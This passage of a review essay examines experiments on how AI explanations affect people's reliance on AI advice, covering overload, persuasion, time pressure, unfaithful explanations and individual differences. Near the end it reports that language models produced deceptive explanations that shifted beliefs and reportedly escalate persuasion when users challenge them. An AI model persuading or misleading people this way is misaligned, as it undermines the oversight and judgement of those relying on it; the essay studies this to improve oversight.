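On the puzzles, the joint accuracy identity gives 0.6 × 0.842 + 0.4 × 0.162 = 0.570 for written explanations and 0.6 × 0.758 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.605 for probabilities. Compared with people who saw written explanations, those who saw probabilities lost 5 points by following less of the right advice and gained 8.5 points by correcting more errors. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, written explanations would produce the higher joint accuracy once 0.084p exceeded 0.213(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy. This happens when p is above about 0.72. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, written explanations would then give better overall results, even though people would correct fewer than half as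 many of the AI's errors as they would with probabilities.

However, the difference in error recovery was not statistically significant (p = .055). The earlier version's abstract said that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and error recovery than explanations, while the later version calls them only "descriptively strongest". The earlier claim needs caution partly because the analysis treated a calculated policy as another group of participants. This policy accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart and otherwise used the person's answer. The researchers calculated its 69.5% result from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities. The later version uses the policy only as a benchmark and finds that no form of support significantly improved on showing the AI's answer alone.

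The puzzle groups also saw different AI models and different puzzles. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model that solved 10 of 16 puzzles. The probabilities came from a network that was trained on this kind of puzzle and got 87.9% of its test set right. The researchers chose different puzzles for each group so that each AI would have the same accuracy in the experiment. Some of the gap in error recovery could therefore come from the puzzles.

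Language-model explanations did much better on the logic questions, where people who had them scored 12.5 points higher than the AI alone. This may be complementary performance, but Cohen and colleagues had no group that answered these questions without AI. They also report the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy, so at least one is probably a mistake. The accuracy gain is large enough to take seriously, but a replication with larger groups could well find a smaller one.

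The researchers suggest that written explanations work for logic and not for patterns because people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. Cognitive fit theory would predict this, and it matches the poor results of written directions in the mazes.

The instructions to the language models suggest another reason. For the puzzles, the researchers asked for three or four lines on the best choice. For the logic questions, they asked for one or two sentences on every answer option and showed people the output unedited, so someone who doubted the AI's choice could read its assessment of the alternatives. The human experts' explanations, which came from an earlier experiment, were at most two sentences long, so this broader coverage may also partly explain the language model's advantage over the experts.

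Probabilities did badly on the logic questions because the language model often gave very high figures for wrong answers. The researchers obtained these figures by asking the model how confident it was in each option. On the puzzles, the network had usually spread its probabilities more widely, which gave people some warning.

The earlier version also argues that ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to performance, but the ratings within these two experiments do not support that very well. People rated probabilities highest for both trust and clarity on the puzzles, and the language model's explanations highest for both on the logic questions. In each case, people were also most accurate with the support they rated highest. The first experiment is better evidence for the claim.

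### Heatmaps in a factory and a hospital task

Explanations can be useful in visual tasks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps with people who do visual inspection for a living. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In an online experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the score.

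The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items people identified and the share of sound items they passed. It suits this task because only 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, so someone who passed everything would score 86% on plain accuracy. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists, and neither group took longer with them.

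The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on only about five images in each experiment. It is therefore possible to estimate how many images the average person got right, and why:

| Average per person | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI predictions followed | 182.3 of 195 | 192.3 of 195 | 32.6 of 45 | 36.9 of 45 |
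| AI errors corrected | 4.3 of 5 | 4.8 of 5 | 2.9 of 5 | 2.5 of 5 |
| Correct decisions | 186.6 of 200 | 197.1 of 200 | 35.5 of 50 | 39.5 of 50 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from people following correct advice more often. With heatmaps, each worker made about ten fewer needless overrides and, on average, half an additional correction. The workers' error recovery rose from 86.4% to 96.9%, while the radiologists' fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. The radiologists' decline may be due to chance because there were so few errors per person, but their result is not evidence that heatmaps help people catch an AI's mistakes.

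The AI alone would have been right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays, more than the average radiologist in either group. But the radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, while the AI found 71.4%. The radiologists were cautious and accepted many false alarms, and the heatmaps removed some of these. For a hospital that considers a missed lesion much worse than an extra scan, the radiologists could be the safer choice.

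The factory heatmaps were easy to check because they marked places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one, and each worker had a picture of a faultless board on the screen. If the heatmap marked a corner, the worker could compare that corner in both pictures and see whether a component was missing. The radiologists had no reference picture for the X-ray. A heatmap could direct them to a shadow on the lung, but they still had to judge whether it was a lesion.

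Both groups of workers had the reference picture, so the picture alone cannot explain the improvement. Senoner and colleagues did not test the heatmaps without it, so their results don't show how much the combination matters. They repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of circuit boards, and heatmaps raised these workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. That fits the idea that the check required comparison more than expertise.

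Conditions in a factory may be less favourable than in the experiment. Normally, fewer than 14% of boards are defective, and a worker who has seen hundreds in a row without a defect may look less carefully. The main analysis left out six workers who did not finish within the 35-minute limit, but the result held when the researchers included them.

### Higher stakes

If people choose how carefully to check, they should check more carefully when mistakes cost more. In the fourth maze study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower at 50 cents, and the drawn path reduced it further. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as support for the benefit side of their model.

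In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that higher stakes increased overreliance. Fifty-two people examined pictures of invented creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the £1.50 bonus would shrink if accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the £4.50 bonus would shrink if accuracy fell below 90%. The high-stakes group took longer over decisions with the AI, was no more accurate, and accepted more of the AI's errors.

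Johnson also examined cases in which people were right on their own and then saw wrong advice. At low stakes, the odds that they kept their right answer roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time they took (odds ratio 3.09). At raised stakes, extra time made almost no difference (odds ratio 3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99). These figures don't support the abstract's claim that people deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer.

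Anyone who traces a maze patiently will find the exit, so a larger bonus leads to better answers. Diagnosing the creatures, by contrast, required people to notice slight differences in shape and posture, and Johnson suggests that they may have remained unsure however long they looked. A person who is unsure and afraid of a costly mistake may prefer to share the responsibility with the AI. The experiment was small, though, and both groups' median rating for the importance of a correct diagnosis was the highest possible, so the larger bonus and the 90% target may have affected people more than the seriousness of the disease did. Johnson used no explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a checkable one would have made the extra effort useful.

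Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both the stakes and the explanations. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw written explanations from ChatGPT. Participants earned 50 cents for each right answer and, on some reviews, lost 80 cents for a wrong one.

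The AI was right on exactly half of the reviews, so written explanations could not improve accuracy just by persuading people to agree with it more often. Yet people who saw the explanations were significantly more accurate than both other groups. This is surprising because ChatGPT, which wrote the explanations, had only been told the AI's answer and asked to justify it. Perhaps it wrote weaker arguments for wrong answers, and people noticed.

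The threat of losing money did not consistently make people more careful. Among those with written explanations, it reduced how often they switched to right advice by 5% and how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice by 8%. Those with no explanations also kept fewer right answers, by 6%.

### Less time

Time limits hurt people's use of the AI's advice more than the threat of losing money did. For another third of the reviews, Haduong and Smith paid the bonus only if people answered within 30 seconds. People who saw written explanations became significantly worse both at adopting right advice and at rejecting wrong advice. People who saw highlighted words also declined on both measures, but less clearly. Reading an argument and comparing it with the review takes longer than glancing at a few marked words, so when people hurry, they may lose the benefit of written explanations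 first.

However, an explanation that people can read quickly may still not help them check the AI. Heatmaps helped the factory workers, who spent only about five seconds on each image, but not the people with electrode caps, who had a similar amount of time. The factory heatmaps marked a visible difference between two pictures, while the others marked part of a blurred photograph that people still had to recognise.

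*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hurried people accept more wrong advice. Participants prescribed medicines to aliens by applying lists of rules, a task adapted from the experiments of Lage and colleagues. The AI recommended a medicine and named a symptom that justified it. It chose the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the advice at once, and others only after giving their own answer. When participants were under time pressure, a clock on the screen showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

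In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without clocks. Among people who saw the advice at once, overreliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant (p = .13). In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without clocks. The clocks significantly increased overreliance among those who saw the advice at once (p = .008). People who saw the advice at once also worked faster than those who had to answer first, and were about as accurate overall.

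When the AI recommended an inferior medicine, the symptom named in the explanation helped people confirm that the medicine was allowed, but not that it was the best one available. To find that out, they had to work through the other rules, which is the kind of extra step that people skip under time pressure. Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so Swaroop and colleagues cannot show whether the explanations eased or worsened the effect of time pressure.

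*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar but weaker sign of the effect in pathology. Under time pressure, people's estimates moved closer to the AI's advice, with average reliance rising from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their confidence hardly changed. These averages include both right and wrong advice, so they do not show how much of the increase was overreliance.

Time pressure can also make people hurry more than they need to. Haduong and Smith's participants had 30 seconds for each timed review and used about 20, although they took about 30 when there was no limit. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast in the next period, when there was none. This is probably why that experiment found so little difference between working with and without time pressure. It also suggests that loan officers who rush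 through a busy morning may check less carefully in the afternoon, even if the queue has cleared.

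## Experiments on explanations that persuade

People may accept wrong advice because they have no time to check it, or because a short, clear explanation leaves them feeling there is nothing to check. Suppose the loan officer's screen shows one sentence: "This applicant recently missed two payments and already carries heavy debts, so a new loan would be risky." It takes a few seconds to read and sounds like something a sensible colleague would say. The officer now sees less reason to open the credit file, even though the missed payments belong to someone else.

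This is persuasion, in which an explanation makes people more willing to agree without making them better at judging whether the advice is right. Like overload, it can lower error recovery, but it tends to look different and calls for different remedies:

| | Overload | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Slow work, or skipped material | Fast acceptance |
| Confidence | Often low, with complaints about effort | High |
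| Why the officer misses the error | The cue is lost among other items | The officer sees no need to look for a cue |
| Effect of more time | Should help | May change little |
| Remedy | Cut or reorder the material | Ask for the officer's own view first, show evidence against the advice, or link each reason to the file |

A bank that replaced the twenty reasons with the single sentence might remove the overload but cause persuasion. Pace and confidence are only rough signs of persuasion. Better evidence is a similar increase in how often people follow right advice and wrong advice. Researchers can also apply the label too readily. For example, SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) points out that Cohen and colleagues dropped the word "persuasion" when they revised their paper.

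### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Many early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI alone usually did better than the person and the AI together. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have looked helpful.

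Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer LSAT logic questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. People who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by accepting all the AI's advice.

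Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence figure. Some groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and one or two sentences for the logic questions. One of the researchers wrote the sentences and argued for wrong options in the same tone and at the same length as for right ones, so when the AI was wrong, people read a competent argument for its answer.

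Every group that had AI help did better than people alone or the AI alone. But adding an explanation to the confidence figure never significantly improved accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the figure alone and 88% with the figure and an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out.

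Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right, which few overseers do. This resembles the result for easy biographies, where highlights helped people who already had a firm answer.

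The researchers also tried to weaken the persuasive effect by presenting arguments against the AI's answer. One group always saw explanations for the AI's two most likely answers. Another saw both only when the AI's confidence was below its median, and otherwise saw one. For the reviews, this second approach showed counter-arguments for most of the AI's mistakes. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50, and seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. People agreed with the AI less on those 25 reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25, so doubting it more could lead people to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

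### Neutral and persuasive wording

If explanations cause problems by persuading people, more persuasive wording should make those problems worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a direct test of this with 320 people. Half judged whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a class. Each person made 20 decisions with predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and prompt.

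One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty, so differences in their effects probably did not come from the amount of text. The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance, lower accuracy and weaken calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

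| Explanation | Reliance compared with prediction alone | People who did better than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral | Significantly higher (p = .03) | 31.2% |
| Somewhat persuasive | Higher, but not significantly (p < .09) | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive | No significant difference | 23.8% |

Accuracy, calibration and the share of people who did better than the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may explain why accuracy did not change significantly. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss an increase that small.

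The neutral style produced the clearest rise in reliance, which suggests that a plausible explanation in ordinary language can persuade people without rhetoric. The extreme style used exaggerated and manipulative language, and the researchers think people may not have found it convincing. Its readers also took the longest to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. How quickly people accept an explanation is therefore an unreliable sign of how well they are deciding, since a heavy-handed argument can make them hesitate without improving their decisions.

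### Wrong rejections in a funding competition

Persuasion matters more when people have real work to finish. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. They asked 228 people to screen 48 submissions to a health equity competition. Seventy-two screeners were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

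Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with those recommendations and written rationales. MIT Solve's staff considered three of the five criteria objective, such as whether the applicant had built a prototype, and two subjective, including whether the submission was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time.

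Screeners who worked alone made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. This rose to 73% when they saw the AI's recommendations and 75% when they also saw its rationales, so most of the increase came from the recommendations. Rationales made no significant difference when the AI failed a submission on objective criteria, but when it failed one on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The pattern was similar for experts and non-experts. Screeners can check the application for a prototype, but it contains no similar fact they can use to test a fluent argument that the idea is weak.

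Overload may have contributed too. Screeners had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each submission. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of the five criteria, so anyone who opened every rationale had about 1,000 words to read in addition to the application. Decision times did not differ between the conditions, so people with rationales presumably skimmed them or spent less time on the application. The experiment cannot distinguish people who found the rationales convincing from those who used them as a shortcut.

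Agreeing with the AI is harmful only when the AI is wrong. In a later version of the work, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that people screened submissions better with either form of AI help than alone. Rationales made people follow the AI more often but did not further improve the quality of screening, and they may have led people to reject more of the unconventional submissions with high potential.

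Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that a 2026 revision goes further, concluding that recommendations improved decisions only when given without rationales. With rationales, screeners more often followed the AI's wrong rejections, turning down submissions that a panel of experts would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that screeners given rationales also passed fewer weak submissions. Part of the effect was therefore a general shift towards rejection, which may suit a fraud check better than a search for new ideas. Neither account reports how much wrong rejections increased, and both call the screeners "experienced", although most were students or recent graduates.

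The researchers tilted the AI's recommendations towards rejection. Because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of its submissions, they had the AI fail any submission that scored below 75% on any criterion. A submission could therefore fail even though GPT-4 rated it more likely than not to meet every criterion. A rationale about an idea's weaknesses would not reveal that a cut-off had decided the result. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* says that the organisation will continue to guard against wrong rejections and is not ready to use AI rationales in its feedback to applicants.

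### People who abandon a right answer

Harm is clearest when a person has the right answer and gives it up. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in an experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's advice. For about half of them, the advice came with a feature attribution. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only 50% of the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing.

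Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations affect people in opposing ways. In their model, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to switch from right to wrong, once the analysis allowed for their other attitudes (a direct link of −0.255). But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more wrong switches (0.211 through trust and 0.217 through responsibility). The total is 0.173, so greater perceived transparency went with more wrong switches overall.

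Responsibility could matter a great deal for oversight. A loan officer who thinks a decision is the system's because it came with an explanation has less reason to look for mistakes, even if she doesn't trust the system much. But the evidence for this causal chain is weaker than it appears in the model. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire at the end. People who had already switched to the AI's answer may have rated the AI more highly to make sense of having switched.

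A direct comparison of the two groups gives less support. The published averages and correlations imply roughly these results per person:

| Change of answer over twelve cars | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| From right to wrong | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| From wrong to right | 0.64 | 0.56 |

With 200 people, a difference of this size in wrong switches could easily be due to chance (p is about .14). The total link between transparency and right switches was 0.174, almost the same as for wrong switches, although Matschak and colleagues emphasise that explanations did not have comparable effects on right switches. The results fit a general rise in reliance at least as well as a special tendency to follow bad advice.

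Matschak and colleagues recommend that interfaces warn people when an explanation may be imprecise, keep explanations visually separate from anything that looks like an endorsement, and have people record their own judgement first. The last step is a form of cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues proposed to make people think before they accept advice. It was not enough in this experiment, because participants had already formed their own answers and both groups still changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

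### Highlighted words and suspicions of bias

Explanations can also persuade people to reject advice. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to identify occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. Some people saw job-related words highlighted, and others saw gendered words highlighted. Those who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often because they suspected bias, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at De-Arteaga's university. Their overrides were no more accurate than the other group's.

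Suppose the AI reads a woman's biography, answers "teacher" and highlights "she". The reader can reasonably object to the AI's method, but the highlight is little evidence about whether the woman is a teacher. If the AI is right on 70% of biographies and people's extra overrides are unrelated to whether it is right, 70 of every 100 extra overrides will replace a right answer.

Highlighting job-related words can instead lead readers to accept a stereotyped mistake. If the AI wrongly calls a woman professor a teacher and highlights "students" and "classroom", its answer looks well founded, and the reader may not correct it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl found that highlights could make the distribution of errors between men and women more or less fair, depending on which words were marked. People reacted to whether the words looked acceptable, so the highlights did not reliably make decisions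 fairer. The absence of gendered words among the highlights is also poor evidence that an AI is unbiased, because it can infer gender from other details.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Forty-eight people without legal expertise made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The charts significantly reduced both ethnic and sex bias compared with unaided decisions.

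However, the recommendations were deliberately balanced, and adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations did alone. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random. No biased system existed, so people could not have been using the figures to identify advice that bias had distorted. The charts may have reminded people to be fair, which is useful but does not require an accurate explanation.

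### Unfaithful and incorrect explanations

Those charts did not describe how any AI worked, and the explanations overseers see in practice may not either. An explanation can be unfaithful to how the system reached its output, or it can be incorrect because it gets the facts of the case wrong or argues badly from them. If the lending system rejected the applicant because of missed payments in the file that belong to someone else, an explanation citing those payments is faithful but incorrect. If the system instead relied on the applicant's postcode, and a language model then wrote a paragraph about the debt ratio, the explanation would be unfaithful even if every figure in it were correct.

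The loan officer can catch the mistake about the missed payments by checking the file. The paragraph about debt would pass the same check, so the officer would not learn that the bank relies on postcodes. Faithfulness therefore matters most when overseers need to know whether a system uses unacceptable reasons. It may matter less for confirming a single answer, as Fok and Weld argue.

Written rationales are especially likely to be unfaithful. Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible narratives that fit its output, and warn against treating them as a record of how it reached a decision. Feature attributions can be unfaithful too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) notes that explanation methods that use only a system's inputs and outputs are often unreliable, and that people can manipulate these methods to hide harmful decisions.

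One common method builds a simpler model that imitates the original and then explains the imitation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that two models can make identical predictions in different ways and so produce different explanations. Suppose that, in a bank's past data, the applicants with debt ratios above 45% were exactly those with missed payments. A system that rejects people for high debt and an imitation that rejects them for missed payments would agree on every past case. Now suppose a new applicant has high debt, and her file lists missed payments that belong to someone else. Once the bank removes them, the imitation would no longer reject her, but the original system still would. An officer who trusted the explanation would wrongly expect the correction to change the decision.

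People often fail to notice when an explanation is incorrect. In Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, well-written arguments for the AI's wrong answers lowered accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Maes and colleagues argue that an explanation from a language model misleads people when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. An obviously bad argument may do little harm, or may even alert the reader, as perhaps happened with ChatGPT's justifications in Haduong and Smith's experiment. Clinicians face a similar problem when a fluent written explanation of a chest X-ray accompanies a wrong finding.

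An overseer who responds to an AI's mistake by asking "are you sure?" may receive a more persuasive argument for the same mistake. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, as saying that systems such as GPT-4 escalate their persuasion when users challenge them.

To judge faithfulness, an overseer would need evidence about the system as well as the case. The loan officer could get some by deleting the missed payments and running the application again. If the output changed to "approve", the missed payments did affect the decision. If it stayed at "reject", the explanation might be unfaithful, or the debt ratio alone might have been enough for a rejection. The officer would need several such tests to tell which, and many interfaces do not allow even one. Developers and auditors with access to the model are much better placed to run these tests, across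 thousands of applications, before any officer has to rely on the explanations.

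## Experiments on individual differences and user control

Average results can hide opposite effects on different people. Suppose error recovery starts at 30% for all of a bank's loan officers, and an explanation raises it to 50% for half of them and lowers it to 10% for the other half. The average stays at 30%, so an experiment that reports only the average will show no effect. If the bank could tell the two groups apart, it could show the explanation only to the officers it helps.

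To do that, the bank would need to know who gains from explanations, not just who does well with them, because some people would do just as well without any. A trait is useful for choosing explanations only if people with it gain more or less from an explanation than other people do.

### Need for cognition

Researchers have repeatedly tested one trait, need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. They measure it with a short questionnaire and usually split participants into two groups at the median score. People who enjoy effortful thinking might study an explanation closely enough to notice a mistake, while others might agree with the AI simply because it gave an explanation.

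Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested this on a task much like the loan officer's. They asked 288 people, most of whom knew little about lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications after practising on eight others. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in tests. Four more groups saw the same information plus an explanation, which was a set of similar past applications, a feature attribution, a rule or a set of counterfactuals. The AI was right on only five of the eight applications, although its displayed accuracy was about 83%.

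Need for cognition made no detectable difference to people's accuracy (p = .78) or to how difficult they found the task (p = .47). The accuracy estimate is fairly precise, with the odds of a right decision 1.03 times as high for people with high scores (95% confidence interval roughly 0.85 to 1.25). If people with low scores got 60% of decisions right, people with high scores would probably have got between 56% and 65%. Both groups said they relied most on the details of the application, then on the explanation, and then on the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected people with low scores to put the AI's answer ahead of its explanation.

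The type of explanation may have mattered more than the trait. People found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature attributions, but the published coefficients suggest that counterfactuals helped when the AI was wrong, multiplying the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 compared with having no AI. When the AI was right, they multiplied the odds by about 1.03. Because people could only accept or reject the AI's advice, this means counterfactuals hardly changed how often they followed correct advice, although Cau and Spano emphasise that effect. The analysis was post hoc and each person saw only three wrong predictions, so the benefit needs testing in a new study.

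Cau and Spano's *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025) does report an effect of need for cognition. It reanalyses the decisions of 242 people from the loan study and from a similar study of job applications. The analysis compares feature attributions with "model-centric" explanations, which are rules or descriptions of how the model works. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, feature attributions seemed to protect people with low need for cognition and mislead people with high need for cognition:

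| Wrong advice followed | Model-centric explanation | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition, as reported | 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition, as reported | 17% | 24% |
| Low need for cognition, job applications, from the coefficients | 81% | 62% |
| High need for cognition, job applications, from the coefficients | 67% | 80% |

The reported percentages appear to describe only the loan task, because the published coefficients imply far more overreliance for job applications. The pattern comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = .041). Cau and Spano call the analysis confirmatory, but it reuses data from the loan study instead of testing the idea on new participants. The "model-centric" rules in the loan study were generated separately for each application, so they were local explanations too.

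The result was clearer for the 1,066 decisions on which the AI was right, a much larger part of the same data. Feature attributions raised the odds of a correct decision by 46% compared with model-centric explanations, and high AI confidence nearly tripled the odds. Both could simply have made people agree with the AI more often.

Other findings on need for cognition are just as hard to repeat. Cau and Spano describe an experiment on music recommendations in which explanations raised the confidence of people with low need for cognition and lowered that of people with high need for cognition. A follow-up by the same team found no such difference. People had to open the explanations in the first experiment, but the explanations were always visible in the second. The trait may therefore affect whether people look at an explanation more than what they do with it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also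 found no sign in their hard mazes that the trait changed how explanations affected overreliance.

### Knowledge and technical background

Knowledge of the subject could help people judge an explanation, but it could also leave the explanation with little to add.

How much an explanation helps may depend on the user's expertise. Cau and Spano summarise a 2022 study by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. When people had some knowledge of the subject, feature attributions did more than other explanations to help them understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and adjust their trust. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of X-rays in which explanations could help people who were not specialists in the task, but specialists did not improve significantly. The two results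 are compatible if explanations are most useful to people who know enough to check them but still make mistakes that the explanations can correct. Neither study tested this across a full range of expertise, so a bank should not assume that its newest officers need the most explanation.

Technical knowledge differs from domain knowledge, since someone can understand machine learning without knowing anything about lending. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a case study in which people familiar with computing seemed to differ from others in how understandable they found the same explanations and how confident the explanations made them. It proposes testing this directly, for example by giving the same explanation to engineers and passengers of self-driving cars.

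*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) looked for individual differences among 149 people who reviewed online comments that an AI had classed as toxic or not. The interface highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each classification. The researchers recorded age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits, then measured how much people engaged with the system, how much they trusted it, and how well they understood its explanations. Experience with AI made no detectable difference to any of these measures. Only age and openness to new experiences were linked to actual understanding, and none of the recorded characteristics was linked to how well people thought they understood.

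With eight characteristics and four outcomes, one or two links between them could easily appear by chance. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment shows who understood it but can't show whose decisions it improved. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that researchers should question tailoring explanations to fine-grained personal characteristics.

### Clinicians who gained and clinicians who lost

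Nicolson and colleagues measured how the same people performed with and without explanations. They asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each clinician judged 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone first, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps to match parts of the image with similar parts of earlier images of fetuses whose ages were known.

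| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the AI's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| AI alone | 9.4 days |

The estimate clearly helped, but the further improvement with explanations was not significant (p = .6). Individual results varied much more than the average suggests. Six clinicians became more accurate with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and that clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

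Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who later called the explanations helpful had tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). A hospital could therefore use clinicians' opinions to decide who should get explanations, but only after a trial period. Those opinions would still be an imperfect guide, since the clinician whose error grew most wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer.

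It is unclear how much of this variation would replicate. Explanations always came last, so practice could have improved some results and tiredness worsened others. The researchers also did not repeat the second stage without explanations to show how much each clinician's accuracy varied from day to day, so some of the smaller gains and losses may be chance. The clinicians were also unused to the task, since they normally estimate age by measuring the head.

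A hospital could tailor explanations to its clinicians by testing each one with and without them on old scans with known answers, using enough scans to distinguish a real difference from chance. Nicolson and colleagues prefer to look for one format that works more evenly for everyone. They suspect that some clinicians did badly because visual comparisons did not match how they reason, and suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines and training people to use them.

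### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see an explanation, which doesn't require knowing their traits. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on cognitive forcing, which did this, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a picture of a meal and replaced it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. The AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

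| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

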